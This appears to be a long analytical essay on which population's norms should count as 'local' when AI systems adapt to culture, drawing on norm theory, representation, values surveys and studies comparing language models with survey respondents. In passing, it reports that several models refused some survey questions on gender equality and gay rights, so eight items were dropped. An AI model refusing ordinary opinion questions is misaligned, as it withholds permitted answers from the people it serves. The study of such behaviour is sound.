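# Whose norms count as local? Disagreement within regions and the problem of representing a population

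## What a local norm is and who might hold it

A local norm is a rule of conduct that people in some place or group follow because they believe that others there follow it and expect it of them. Courts appeal to such norms when they decide what counts as obscene, and companies that build artificial intelligence now appeal to them too. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that a locally relevant system must respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". But people who live in the same place disagree, so somebody has to decide which place counts as local, who speaks for it and what happens to those who think otherwise.

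Suppose a 24-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether she should move out of her parents' house and rent a flat in another city. Her parents oppose it. About half the adults in her country think an unmarried daughter should live at home, and the rest think it is her own business. The chatbot can tell her the choice is hers, as one half of the country believes, or tell her to give way to her parents, which is closer to the other half's view. If it lays out the considerations and leaves her to decide, it still treats the decision as hers, which is what her parents dispute. If it refuses to answer, it leaves her living at home. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar conflict, between family and career, to argue that a model trained towards a consensus of all its users can favour individual autonomy and push aside the norms of people who put the family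 first.

### Values, norms and law

The phrase "local norms" covers several things that can differ in a case like this. One is a person's values, meaning what they hold to be important or right, whatever others think. The daughter may value independence, for example, while her father values closeness.

A social norm depends on what people believe about their neighbours. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) applies the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account of social norms to child marriage. It separates a person's own belief about what people should do from two beliefs about other people. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one should do, often with the further belief that they may punish anyone who does otherwise. A practice is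 a social norm when people hold both expectations and prefer to conform on condition that they hold them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), each person must believe that a "sufficiently large" part of the group, though not necessarily all of it, conforms and expects conformity, and people differ in how large a part they need.

Observers therefore cannot infer a norm from behaviour alone. Suppose nearly every unmarried woman in a town lives with her parents. If the cause is high rents, each family would do the same whatever the others did, and there is no norm to respect. If each family thinks the arrangement is morally right and would keep to it even if no others did, it is a shared moral rule. It is a social norm if families keep to it because they expect gossip if they don't, and would stop once other people's daughters moved out and nobody minded.

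A person's reference group (Bicchieri's term is "reference network") is the people whose conduct and expectations matter to them in this way. In an example from Bicchieri and colleagues, a father deciding on his daughter's marriage does not care what people do in other countries or cities, but he may care about other families in his village, the elders, religious leaders and perhaps some relatives in villages far away. Some of these people can matter much more than others. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Bicchieri's later book, *Norms in the Wild*, gives the example of mothers-in-law, whose expected disapproval may matter especially to women deciding whether to breastfeed from birth.

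According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood offer a rival to Bicchieri's account. They hold that a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members personally support it and a significant proportion know that this is so. This excludes any rule that most members privately reject. Such a rule can still be a norm on Bicchieri's account, since people may keep obeying it in the mistaken belief that their neighbours support it. Anyone who wants to find the local norm therefore has to choose what to measure. A poll of private opinions can measure the support that Brennan and colleagues require, but finding a norm in Bicchieri's sense requires asking people what they expect of each other.

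Laws are easier to find than social norms. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, describes a legal norm as an explicit, mandatory rule that the state formally establishes, specifying the penalties and whom it binds. Social norms are often unspoken, nobody can say when they began, and people enforce them with ridicule, gossip and ostracism. The boundary is partly a matter of definition, since Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, count laws as one kind of explicit norm. Bicchieri's narrower usage is better for discussing disputes because it allows for conflict between law and norm. For example, the law may let a 24-year-old woman live where she likes even though people in her town would shun her family if she did.

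### Three questions and five possible answers to one of them

Anyone who proposes to follow local norms has to settle three questions:

1. Which unit is local? The unit is the area or group whose norms someone treats as the local ones, such as a state, a province, a city, a faith or an online community.
2. Who in the unit holds the norm? The norm holder is the person or body whose view counts as the unit's norm.
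3. What should happen when members of the unit disagree?

The country would be the easiest unit for a company to use, since it usually knows which country a user is in. But the daughter's reference group may be two dozen relatives, some of them abroad, and the colleagues she hopes to have in the other city. The choice of unit can also reverse the answer to "what do most people here think?", for example if 52 per cent of the country thinks she should stay at home but only 35 per cent of her own city does.

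A local norm has at least five possible holders. If the government holds it, the norm is found in statutes and official policy. If the majority holds it, someone has to count opinions. A religious or customary authority, such as a cleric or a council of elders, may claim to know what the community requires. A sample of the public might deliberate and give a qualified answer that no poll would produce. The user, as a member of the community, could also hold the norm. LaCroix (2026) argues more generally in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that one can only ask whether a system is aligned by asking for whom, because developers, users, regulators and the other people it affects often want incompatible things. Developers are not among the five holders, but in practice they often choose which one counts.

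Leibo and colleagues argue that societies work despite a great deal of disagreement that neither better information nor argument will remove, because they have ways of settling conflicts. They add that trying to align everyone may end with one group imposing its values on others. If they are right, more careful measurement will not reveal a single norm where members disagree. Someone has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one decision, and decide what protection to give an internal minority, the members who disagree with the group's rules or lose out under them.

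### Why defer to local norms at all

One reason is coordination, because people do better when they can rely on each other to act in expected ways. Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Without a norm, a player who defects against a cooperator gets the best result, so both defect, and each ends up with their third-best result when they could have had their second-best. A norm of cooperation, backed by disapproval, changes the payoffs so that mutual cooperation brings the best result and defecting against a cooperator brings only the third-best. The new game has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody follows the norm and one in which nobody does, and a person who deviates alone from either does worse. On this reasoning, the norm's holders are the people who will reward or punish the daughter, which means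 her reference group, and a local majority is a rough proxy for that group.

However, coordination is a weaker reason than it looks. Bicchieri's analysis applies to any established norm, and one of its examples is honour killing, a norm that everyone living under it might be better off without. The daughter needs to know that others will punish her for deviating, but the threat of punishment does not make the norm good. It is a stronger reason to tell her how her relatives are likely to react than to tell her to obey them.

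A different reason is self-rule. People who live together are entitled to make their own rules rather than have a company in another country make them. The natural holder of a local norm is then whichever body the members have empowered to decide, such as an elected government, or customary leaders where the group governs itself through them. The argument is weaker where members had no say in who governs.

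Respect for persons, the idea that adults should run their own lives by their own judgment, makes the user the holder of the norm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* relies on something close to this idea when explaining why the company's models should generally follow instructions even where some people would dislike the result. It cites "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" and the company's wish not to adjudicate morality at a very broad level. Respect for persons does not settle everything either, because the daughter's parents are also persons and they are not in the conversation.

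So the reasons can support different answers in a single case. Her neighbours expect her to stay, her parliament has given adults the right to leave, and she wants to go. Dividing the reasons this way is a tool for reading cases, not a finding about them, and other divisions are possible. When someone invokes local norms, it helps us ask which reason they are relying on and whether the holder they have chosen fits that reason.

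### Speaking for people and resembling them

Unless the user is the one who holds the norm, someone has to represent everybody else, and "represent" has more than one meaning. Most discussion of this starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises. In authorised representation, a person speaks for others because they gave that person the power to do so, for example by election, and the test is whether the person obtained the position properly. In descriptive representation, a person stands for others by resembling them, as a random sample resembles its population, and the test is how accurate the likeness is. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* illustrates the contrast with ordinary usage, in which an elected member represents voters by acting for them, while a picture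 represents its subject by portraying it as something.

Pitkin objected that descriptive representation leaves no room for accountability, because voters cannot remove a sample as they can a member of parliament who ignores them. Defenders reply that resemblance achieves things that elections fail to achieve. Anne Phillips argues that people from excluded groups raise interests that others overlook. Jane Mansbridge argues that resemblance is most valuable where a group mistrusts outsiders or has not yet put its interests into words. Iris Marion Young warned that a Latino representative may in effect speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. A representative or sample resembles a population only in certain respects, and whoever chooses those respects decides which differences are left out.

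One body can combine both kinds of representation. The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly consisted of lay citizens who held no elected office, but it was more than a group of typical people because it had a mandate to assess and design an electoral system for the province. A language model that reproduces a country's survey answers may reflect the population well, but it has no such mandate, since nobody in that population has asked it to speak for them.

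### How a model comes to follow norms

A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous amount of human writing, which also teaches it much about what people treat as acceptable. Its developers then train it on human judgements. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

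Most such systems, Bao and colleagues note, use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores a and b: P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). If 60 per cent of raters prefer the answer that tells the daughter the choice is hers, the formula scores that answer about 0.41 higher. A model that only maximises the score will give that answer every time and never reflect the view of the other 40 per cent. Developers usually soften this effect by adding a penalty for straying far from the earlier model. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that fitting an "average" preference treats human variation as noise. Bao and colleagues also point out that alignment datasets filter out examples on which raters disagree, so some of the variation never reaches the formula.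 The formula works the same way for any group of raters, so a developer who recruits raters has already partly chosen the norm holder.

AI companies also write rules for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, including under moral uncertainty and disagreement, and OpenAI has its Model Spec. Models can also receive instructions at the time of use. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from the company, developers who build products on the model, and users. One of these developers could tell the model to respect local customs. Unless the instruction also says whose customs, the model still has to choose a unit and a holder.

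### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model could do justice to people who disagree.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The daughter would get both the case for going and the case for staying. Sorensen and colleagues concede that the window is hard to define and that a badly drawn one produces false balance. They suggest that a model could also state how much support each answer has. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to give such answers directly, whereas an earlier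 system had to merge the outputs of several community-specific models.

A steerably pluralistic model takes a question and an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a group, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute. For example, it can answer as a devout rural family would, or reason from individual liberty. Someone must decide which attributes to allow, and broad ones encourage stereotypes. Asking the model to answer as people in a user's country would is a poor instruction when half of them disagree with the other half.

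A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as some population G does: P(model gives answer y to question x) ≈ P(member of G gives answer y to question x). If 52 per cent of G would tell the daughter to stay, the model would tell her to stay in about 52 of every 100 conversations. This is useful for simulating a population or piloting a survey, two of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. It is an odd way to give advice, because the daughter has only one conversation and would get her answer by something like a lottery. The model would also repeat harmful opinions about as often as members of G hold them.

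Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence, some of it from their own experiments, that standard alignment methods can reduce this kind of pluralism by making a model's spread of answers less like a population's. Reversing that effect requires a target, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as uncertain because researchers can only estimate it from the people they have observed. Reversing it also requires choosing G. Sorensen and colleagues ask what the target population would be for a general product like ChatGPT, but do not answer. For the daughter's question, G could be her country, her city, her faith or women of her age, and the proportions would probably differ in each.

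## International values surveys: how much people differ between countries and within them

A company that uses the user's country to decide which norms are local assumes that it can infer a good deal about a person's values from their country. Social scientists have tested this assumption for decades by asking people in many countries the same questions. In most of these surveys, people give their own opinions, so the results measure values and are only indirect evidence of social norms.

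### The between-country share

To put a number on national differences, researchers usually compute the between-country share, the part of all variation in an answer that comes from differences between country averages. Many papers report it as an "intraclass correlation". Variation here means variance, the average squared distance from the average, and the total splits into two parts:

between-country share = B / (B + W)

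B is the variance of the country averages around the overall average. W is the variance of individuals around their own country's average. The share would be 100 per cent if everybody agreed with their compatriots but countries differed, and zero if every country had the same average.

In a hypothetical survey, people in two countries with equal populations rate the importance of obedience. The average rating is 0 in one country and 1 in the other, and the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a person from the national average, is 1 in each. The overall average is 0.5, so each country's average lies 0.5 away from it, and the variance between countries (B) is 0.5² = 0.25. The variance within countries (W) is 1² = 1. Differences between countries therefore account for 0.25 / 1.25, or 20 per cent, of the total variance.

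If one person is picked at random from each country and the ratings follow a bell curve, the difference between their ratings averages 1, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The person from the country with the higher average then gives the higher rating about 76 per cent of the time. Guessing from nationality alone would therefore be wrong for nearly one pair in four, compared with one in two for guessing by coin toss.

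On a yes-or-no question, two countries can have opposite majorities even when little of the variance lies between them. Suppose 60 per cent of people in one country and 40 per cent in the other approve of an unmarried daughter moving out. If approval counts as 1 and disapproval as 0, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The between-country variance, B, is 0.1² = 0.01 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so only 4 per cent of the variance is between countries. Two people from the same country agree 52 per cent of the time, and two people from different countries agree 48 per cent of the time. A chatbot that followed the majority in each country would still give opposite advice in the two countries.

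The share can also be relatively high when majorities in both countries agree. If 95 per cent of people approve in one country and 55 per cent in the other, the share is about 21 per cent, but a majority approves in both. The share measures how well a person's country predicts their view, so it is a poor guide for anyone who plans to follow majorities. They would do better to look at the percentages themselves.

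### How large is it?

Differences between countries often account for a small share of the variation in people's answers. Geert Hofstede, the Dutch psychologist whose country scores for traits such as individualism shaped most later research on national culture, put the share in his own survey at 4.2 per cent, as McSweeney (2013) points out in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw*. Gerhart and Fang recalculated the share from Hofstede's data and got roughly 2 to 4 per cent.

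One survey might have an odd questionnaire or an odd sample. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, therefore used three datasets that measure values in different ways:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries
- the World Values Survey, with 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries.

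Across countries, people agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence. Differences between countries accounted for little of the variation in some values, but for about a quarter of it in the value of being devout. For a value to look like a nation's shared culture, people within a country must largely agree about it and countries must differ. Only conformity values showed that pattern.

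Fischer and Schwartz tested for two flaws that could have produced this result and ruled both out. The first is that people may rate themselves against their compatriots, so that a fairly obedient person in a very obedient country gives a middling answer and the national difference disappears. The second is that people in some countries may choose high ratings whatever the question.

The exception matters for the daughter in the earlier example because conformity values in Schwartz's scheme include obedience and honouring one's parents. If any value supports a national answer to her question, it is probably conformity. But the finding only makes conformity a good candidate for national culture, and it concerns how much people value obedience in general. Two people who value obedience equally may disagree about whether a 24-year-old owes it to her parents.

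### Occupation and class as rivals to country

If we learn so little about people's values from their country, perhaps we can learn more from another grouping. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's four scales. Power distance is the extent to which people accept inequality of power. Individualism is a preference for acting as an individual rather than as a member of a group. Masculinity, a poorly chosen name, is the weight people give to competition and success over care and quality of life. Uncertainty avoidance is how nervous people get in unclear situations.

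Taras and colleagues found that only 16 to 21 per cent of the variation in work values lay between countries, which leaves about 80 per cent within them. Occupation, in seven categories that ranged from workers to top managers and included students, accounted for about half the variation in power distance. It also explained more of the variation in individualism than country did, though country explained more in masculinity (18.5 per cent against 12.8). Socio-economic class gave similar results to occupation, since the researchers had inferred class largely from people's jobs. Age and gender explained very little. The researchers suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to a Shanghai lawyer's than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

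Each data point behind the 80 per cent figure is the average of a whole sample, such as a group of managers in one study, though people often quote the figure as if it described individuals. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals before the comparison begins, which is probably a large part of why country explains so much more of the variation here than in Hofstede's own data. It also inflates the share explained by occupation, because reducing a sample of managers to one number hides their disagreement with each other.

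To get enough data, Taras and colleagues treated the Arab countries as a single country, and did the same with the former Soviet republics, the Scandinavian countries and all of Africa except South Africa, so a difference between Egypt and Morocco counts as variation within a country. The estimate that 80 per cent of variation lies within countries is therefore probably too high for sample averages, though it is probably too low for individual people.

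Some of the groupings that explained more variation in values than country did are themselves characteristics of countries. Economic freedom and long-term unemployment each accounted for close to half the variation in power distance, but the researchers measured both for a whole country at a given date. This suggests that a country's circumstances shape its people's values, so it hardly shows that borders are irrelevant.

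One method searches for the number of groups that best fits the data. For individualism it found four groups, divided mainly by personal and national wealth, with the poor more collectivist and the rich more individualist. The other three scales needed seven or eight groups. If these results are right, a chatbot that adjusted to a user's country would miss a division that exists within most countries.

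### The defence of the nation

Some researchers accept this variation between individuals and still defend the nation as a cultural unit. The best-known maps of world values, by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, place each country at its people's average on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Inglehart and Welzel argue that these averages correlate with economic development and democracy in ways that no study of individuals alone would reveal.

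Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue in *On "Nationology"* that culture is by definition collective, so individual differences are the wrong thing to count. They prefer to average answers first so that random noise cancels out, which they call the "miracle of aggregation". When they averaged World Values Survey answers within each town or region, differences between nations accounted for most of the remaining variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groups explained very little more. Welzel (2021), in *Nationology*, compares a national culture to a gravitational field, with subcultures orbiting inside it.

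Both sides can be right about the same data. In the example of the two countries, B was 0.25 and W was 1. Suppose that 0.9 of W comes from differences between people in the same town and 0.1 from differences between the averages of towns in the same country. The between-country share is then 20 per cent among individuals (0.25 / 1.25) and 71 per cent among town averages (0.25 / 0.35), because the second calculation leaves out the disagreement between people in the same town.

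Some of that disagreement is noise, because people misread questions, tick the wrong box or answer differently on another day. These errors mostly cancel in a national average but remain in W, so they make a country look more divided than it is. If half of W in the example were error, the true between-country share would be 0.25 / 0.75, or 33 per cent instead of 20. The smallest estimates would still be small. On the same assumption, Hofstede's 4.2 per cent would rise only to about 8.

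The rest of W comes from real disagreement between people. A researcher comparing nations can reasonably set that disagreement aside, but the argument for averaging doesn't hold for a company whose chatbot talks to the dissenters. An average also can't distinguish a country where everyone gives a rating of 5 out of 10 from one where half the people give 1 and half give 9. Tests that compare a language model with a country's average answers can't distinguish them either.

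In later work, Schwartz offered a different defence. He argued that a society's culture lies outside individuals, in the values that its schools, courts, markets and other institutions express, and that people adapt to it whether or not they agree with it or with each other. A low between-country share of the variation in individuals' values is then compatible with national culture, because national culture doesn't depend on agreement. This argument is better than the one from averaging, but it locates norms in institutions rather than in people. Someone who accepted it and wanted to know a country's norms about daughters should read the family law and watch how landlords treat single women, and could largely ignore opinion polls.

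### Do regions fall into national groups?

In 2012, Minkov and Hofstede tried to test whether nations are meaningful cultural units without assuming that they are. They took the average answers to 26 value questions in 299 administrative regions of 28 countries and used cluster analysis to group regions with similar patterns of answers, regardless of borders. If nations had no cultural meaning, the regions of one country should scatter across different groups. In sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew the borders with little regard for language or culture, 58 of 64 regions were grouped with the other regions of their own country.

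*National Culture and Africa Revisited* (Van Pinxteren, 2019) identifies a weakness in comparing regional averages. If two ethnic groups with very different values are spread evenly over a country's two regions, both regions will have the national average, however far apart the groups are. Regions can cluster neatly by country because regional borders cut across cultural divisions.

Van Pinxteren repeated Minkov and Hofstede's analysis with ethnic and language groups, using the Afrobarometer survey of 2014 and 2015. Of 187 groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 (67 per cent) clustered with others from their own country, compared with 91 per cent in Minkov and Hofstede's analysis. All twelve Liberian groups clustered together, but Zambia's four groups were in four different clusters, and no cluster contained more than three of Uganda's fourteen groups.

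Some of the gap between 67 and 91 per cent may come from Afrobarometer's questions, which are mostly about democracy and government, and some from the longer list of countries. But a gap remains in the five countries that both analyses covered, where 87 per cent of regions and 63 per cent of ethnolinguistic groups clustered nationally. How strongly people appear to cluster by nation therefore depends on how one groups them within it. The nation also seems to be a much better unit in Liberia than in Uganda, which is a reason to doubt that a single rule would suit every market.

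### Which topics vary most?

A single percentage for "culture" may be a mistake. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, asked instead which parts of life vary most between countries. Their full dataset covers 147,260 people in 88 countries, but it contains too many Western countries, so for most results they used a smaller version with 243 questions and 87,882 people in 59 countries.

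Twenty judges sorted the questions into seven topics. The average between-country share was highest for sexuality, at 31 per cent, followed by religion at 26. Corruption and migration each averaged 17 per cent, economic questions 13, and science and technology 9. The judges were all university-educated native English speakers, but the survey's own categories gave similar results. No question had a share above 50 per cent, so even on the questions that divided countries most, people differed more within countries than between them.

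The importance of family had one of the lowest shares, since people almost everywhere say that family matters. The daughter's question is still hard, though. Saucier and colleagues surveyed 8,883 people, nearly all of them students, in 33 countries for *Cross-cultural differences in a global "Survey of World Views"* and found that some of the largest differences were in family roles and living arrangements. Her father and a father in a country where most daughters leave home at 19 may care equally about their families, but they disagree about who should live with whom. A question on the importance of family would not pick up that disagreement.

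Palikot and colleagues also repeated their calculations for 7 cultural zones, 791 regions and 3,524 towns and other residential areas. The questions that varied most between countries also varied most between the other units, with correlations above 0.92. This is weaker evidence for using countries as the unit than it appears, because every town lies inside a country. Towns in Sweden and towns in Egypt differ partly because Sweden and Egypt do, and the correlation would be high even if towns in the same country were identical. To learn whether towns are worth using as units, researchers would need to measure how much information towns add once the country is known.

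The choice of countries also mattered. The shares for individual questions in the 59-country and 88-country datasets correlated at only 0.60. Under the formula, adding a third country of the same size to the first example, with an average of 0.5 and the same spread of opinion, lowers the share from 20 to 14 per cent, even though opinion in the first two countries hasn't changed. Because the between-country share depends on the set of countries as well as the question, a company can't look up the share for religion and apply it to the six countries where it operates.

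### Differences within China

A national average can hide differences between regions, and those differences can be hard to establish. In China, Van de Vliert and colleagues surveyed 1,662 people in 16 provinces in 2013 and found more collectivism in the north, which has a harsher climate and a less developed economy. A year later, Talhelm and colleagues studied 1,019 university students from 28 provinces and found more collectivism in the south. They attributed it to rice farming, which takes more cooperation than growing wheat.

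In *Understanding Regional Cultural-Psychological Variations and Their Sources in China* (2026), Cai, Ji and colleagues ran three much larger studies, with 18,606, 8,167 and 20,590 people. They used eleven measures of individualism and collectivism and tested twenty possible causes, from rainfall and disease to ethnicity and language. The clearest difference was between east and west, with more individualism and less collectivism in the east. They found weaker signs that the south is more individualist than the north, the opposite of what the rice theory predicts. The strongest predictor was modernization, meaning the shift from a rural society to a richer, more urban and more educated one.

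The finding is consistent with the role of wealth in the analysis by Taras and colleagues. It also suggests that any map of regional values will go out of date as cities grow and people move to them. A woman who moves from a village in western China to Shanghai crosses the country's main cultural division, while her parents stay on the other side. When they talk by phone, it is unclear which region's values count as local.

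Their second study measured how people perceived the culture around them as well as what they valued themselves. Perceived culture is closer to a social norm than what most values surveys measure, and the east–west difference appeared in it too.

Provinces and regions can therefore be meaningful units, and not only in China. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* reports a survey of 18,768 people in 60 regions of Russia. The answers produced a scale of individualism and collectivism much like the one that separates countries, with a similar relationship to wealth. But if nations pass one test of being a real cultural unit and regions pass another, no one can use the tests to choose between the two.

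### From a statistical unit to a justified one

These figures are most useful for prediction. If a company knows only a user's country, the between-country share limits how much that helps it guess the user's values. At a share of 20 per cent, guessing the national average instead of the world average reduces the typical error by about 11 per cent. The reduction is about 17 per cent for sexuality, where the share is 31 per cent, and about 5 per cent for science and technology, where it is 9 per cent. These gains are modest, and asking the user a question or two would often help more. The same calculation can show whether knowing the user's province or occupation would improve the guess.

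The argument from self-rule, however, requires a body with authority over the people concerned, and a variance calculation cannot identify one. Occupation may predict attitudes to authority better than country does, but that gives the world's managers no right to decide as a group, because they have no parliament and have never agreed to be governed together. When a country splits 51 to 49 on a question, its parliament's law binds the 49 per cent, even if the between-country share of variance for that question is close to zero.

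Surveys also help little with coordination, because almost everyone in a national sample is a stranger to the daughter. But if the reason for deferring to local norms is respect for persons, surveys are relevant to whose norms should count. The more people differ from others in their country, the more often a national answer will be wrong for the person who receives it, and the stronger the case for letting the user decide.

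In the example with towns, using smaller units would do little to remove disagreement within them. Of the total variance of 1.25, 0.9 lay between people in the same town. If a company replaced two national norms with a separate norm for every town, 72 per cent of the variation would remain within towns, and every town would still have a minority who disagreed with its norm.

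## Testing language models against a country's average answers

To test whether a language model suits a country, researchers often ask it questions from a values survey, compare its answers with the country's average answers and call the gap misalignment. The approach grew out of two 2023 studies, which *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) summarises. Santurkar and colleagues compared models with American opinion polls and found that the models' views resembled those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Durmus and colleagues then extended the comparison to other countries, but they wrote that it was "unclear what to do" when people in the same country disagree (quoted in Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026, *Carefully Considering Culture*).

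### From a survey average to a verdict on advice

Jeripity Venkata (2026) applied the test to advice in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* Three models advised users in ten countries on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a career that conflicts with one's parents' wishes. Two other language models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then compared the ratings with the average answer in the user's country to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale. For example, India's average on the question chosen for women's careers was 2.08, so advice rated 3.9 would count as 1.82 points too individualist.

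Overall, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey averages. The gap was 1.85 points in Nigeria and 0.82 in India, while in Japan the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the average.

These figures depend on which survey question is matched to each dilemma. For the dilemmas about parents and careers, challenging a manager, and questioning a doctor, Jeripity Venkata used question 71, labelled "Authority". *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) lists question 71 of the World Values Survey as asking how much confidence people have in the government. If both studies use the same numbering, the audit used trust in the government to measure how far people should obey their parents, and its results for those three dilemmas mean little.

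Even with a better question, the comparison treats a description of what people think as a standard for what a model should say. Suppose most people in a country think a married woman should give up her job. A chatbot that tells a married woman there that her career matters is giving advice most people in her country would not give, but it has not made a mistake about the country. Whether the advice is a fault depends on whose norm counts. If hers does, the national average is at best a guess at her view. It may be a poor guess, because women who are sure they should stop working have no reason to ask a chatbot about it, so those who do ask are not a random sample of the country.

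### Comparing models with individuals

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), the most detailed study of this kind, Wightman, Bied and De Bie compared models with individual people instead of national averages. They used the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which interviewed 50,116 people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel. They took 47 of its questions about values and opinions, on topics such as trust, climate change and gender equality. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral each question 20 times in English, and used each model's most common answer. They dropped eight questions that at least one model refused to answer all 20 times.

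Each person then received an alignment score for each model, a measure of how close the model's answers are to that person's. For a single question, the score is

alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

and a person's overall score is the average across questions. One question asks whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, on a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). If the daughter's father answers 1 and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

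This method and the usual test can give different results for a divided country. Suppose half the people answer 1, the other half answer 5, and the model answers 3. The country's average is also 3, so the usual test shows no misalignment. But everyone's answer is two points away from the model's, so the average alignment score is only 0.6.

The individual score also has a weakness. In this divided country, any answer the model could give would produce the same average of 0.6, because moving closer to one camp takes it equally far from the other. More generally, the highest score a model can reach is lower where people disagree more, so a low score may reflect division within the country rather than a model that leans away from it. Wightman and colleagues tested for a related problem by scoring an imaginary model that always chose the middle of the scale. They concluded that some groups' habit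 of giving extreme answers may explain part of the differences but not the main patterns.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. The pattern across groups was similar for most models, so the researchers averaged the gaps across all ten. The last column of this table converts the gaps into steps on a five-point question.

| Groups compared (better-matched group first) | Gap in alignment score | Steps on a five-point question |
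|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

Alignment also rose with education, with a noticeable jump between people with master's degrees and those with doctorates. It was lower for more religious people and for the unemployed. These gaps are small on any single question, but nearly all of them favour richer, more educated and less religious people. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on gender equality and gay rights may explain part of the pattern. Most models either refuse those questions or answer in favour of equal rights, which puts them further from people with traditional views.

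### Country or circumstances?

Bulgaria might score lower than Sweden only because its people differ in income, education or religion. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that each country's sample resembled the whole survey on 15 social characteristics. If a country has few people with doctorates, for example, each of them counts for more. If differences in the make-up of the population caused the gaps between countries' scores, reweighting should have narrowed them.

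The reweighting had little effect. The standard deviation of the countries' average scores fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6, and it did not fall by more than 0.0025 for any model. The reweighting did not fully even out religious denomination, so religion may still account for some of the remaining differences between countries.

The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in people's alignment scores lies between countries. Country alone explained 7.3 per cent of the variation for Mistral Large, 27.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 per cent for the other eight models. For every model, country explained at least about as much as all 15 social characteristics together, which include age, education, income and religion. Country and the social characteristics combined explained more than either did alone, up to 42.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.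 This still leaves more than half the variation in how well each model matches people unexplained.

The result changed on 21 questions from Schwartz's questionnaire on basic values. Each question describes a person, such as someone who considers tradition important, and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, country explained much less of the variation on these questions, and less relative to the social characteristics. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clear exception, as country still explained far more of the variation than the social characteristics did.

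Wightman and colleagues think the broader set of questions may capture a country's political climate and media as well as its values. Two people who care equally about tradition may disagree about adoption by gay couples because their countries have had different public debates about it. If so, country is a better unit for a model meant to reflect opinion on public issues than for one meant to reflect general values. The daughter's question involves both. Nobody has yet repeated this analysis outside Europe and Israel.

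### One shared view or several

Measuring how far a model's answers are from those of a country's people does not show whether those people agree with each other. Pothugunta and Lalor examined this question with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. It correlates each pair of people's answers and estimates how much of the pattern in these correlations a single set of shared answers could explain. The more this set explains, the stronger the consensus. Researchers then estimate the shared answers by averaging everyone's responses, giving more weight to people who agree more with the rest.

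Pothugunta and Lalor applied the method to World Values Survey answers on 12 topics in ten countries. They also prompted ten language models in six different ways to answer for each country, which gave 60 sets of model answers per country. They could then compare what the survey respondents and the models each agreed on, and how strongly each group agreed.

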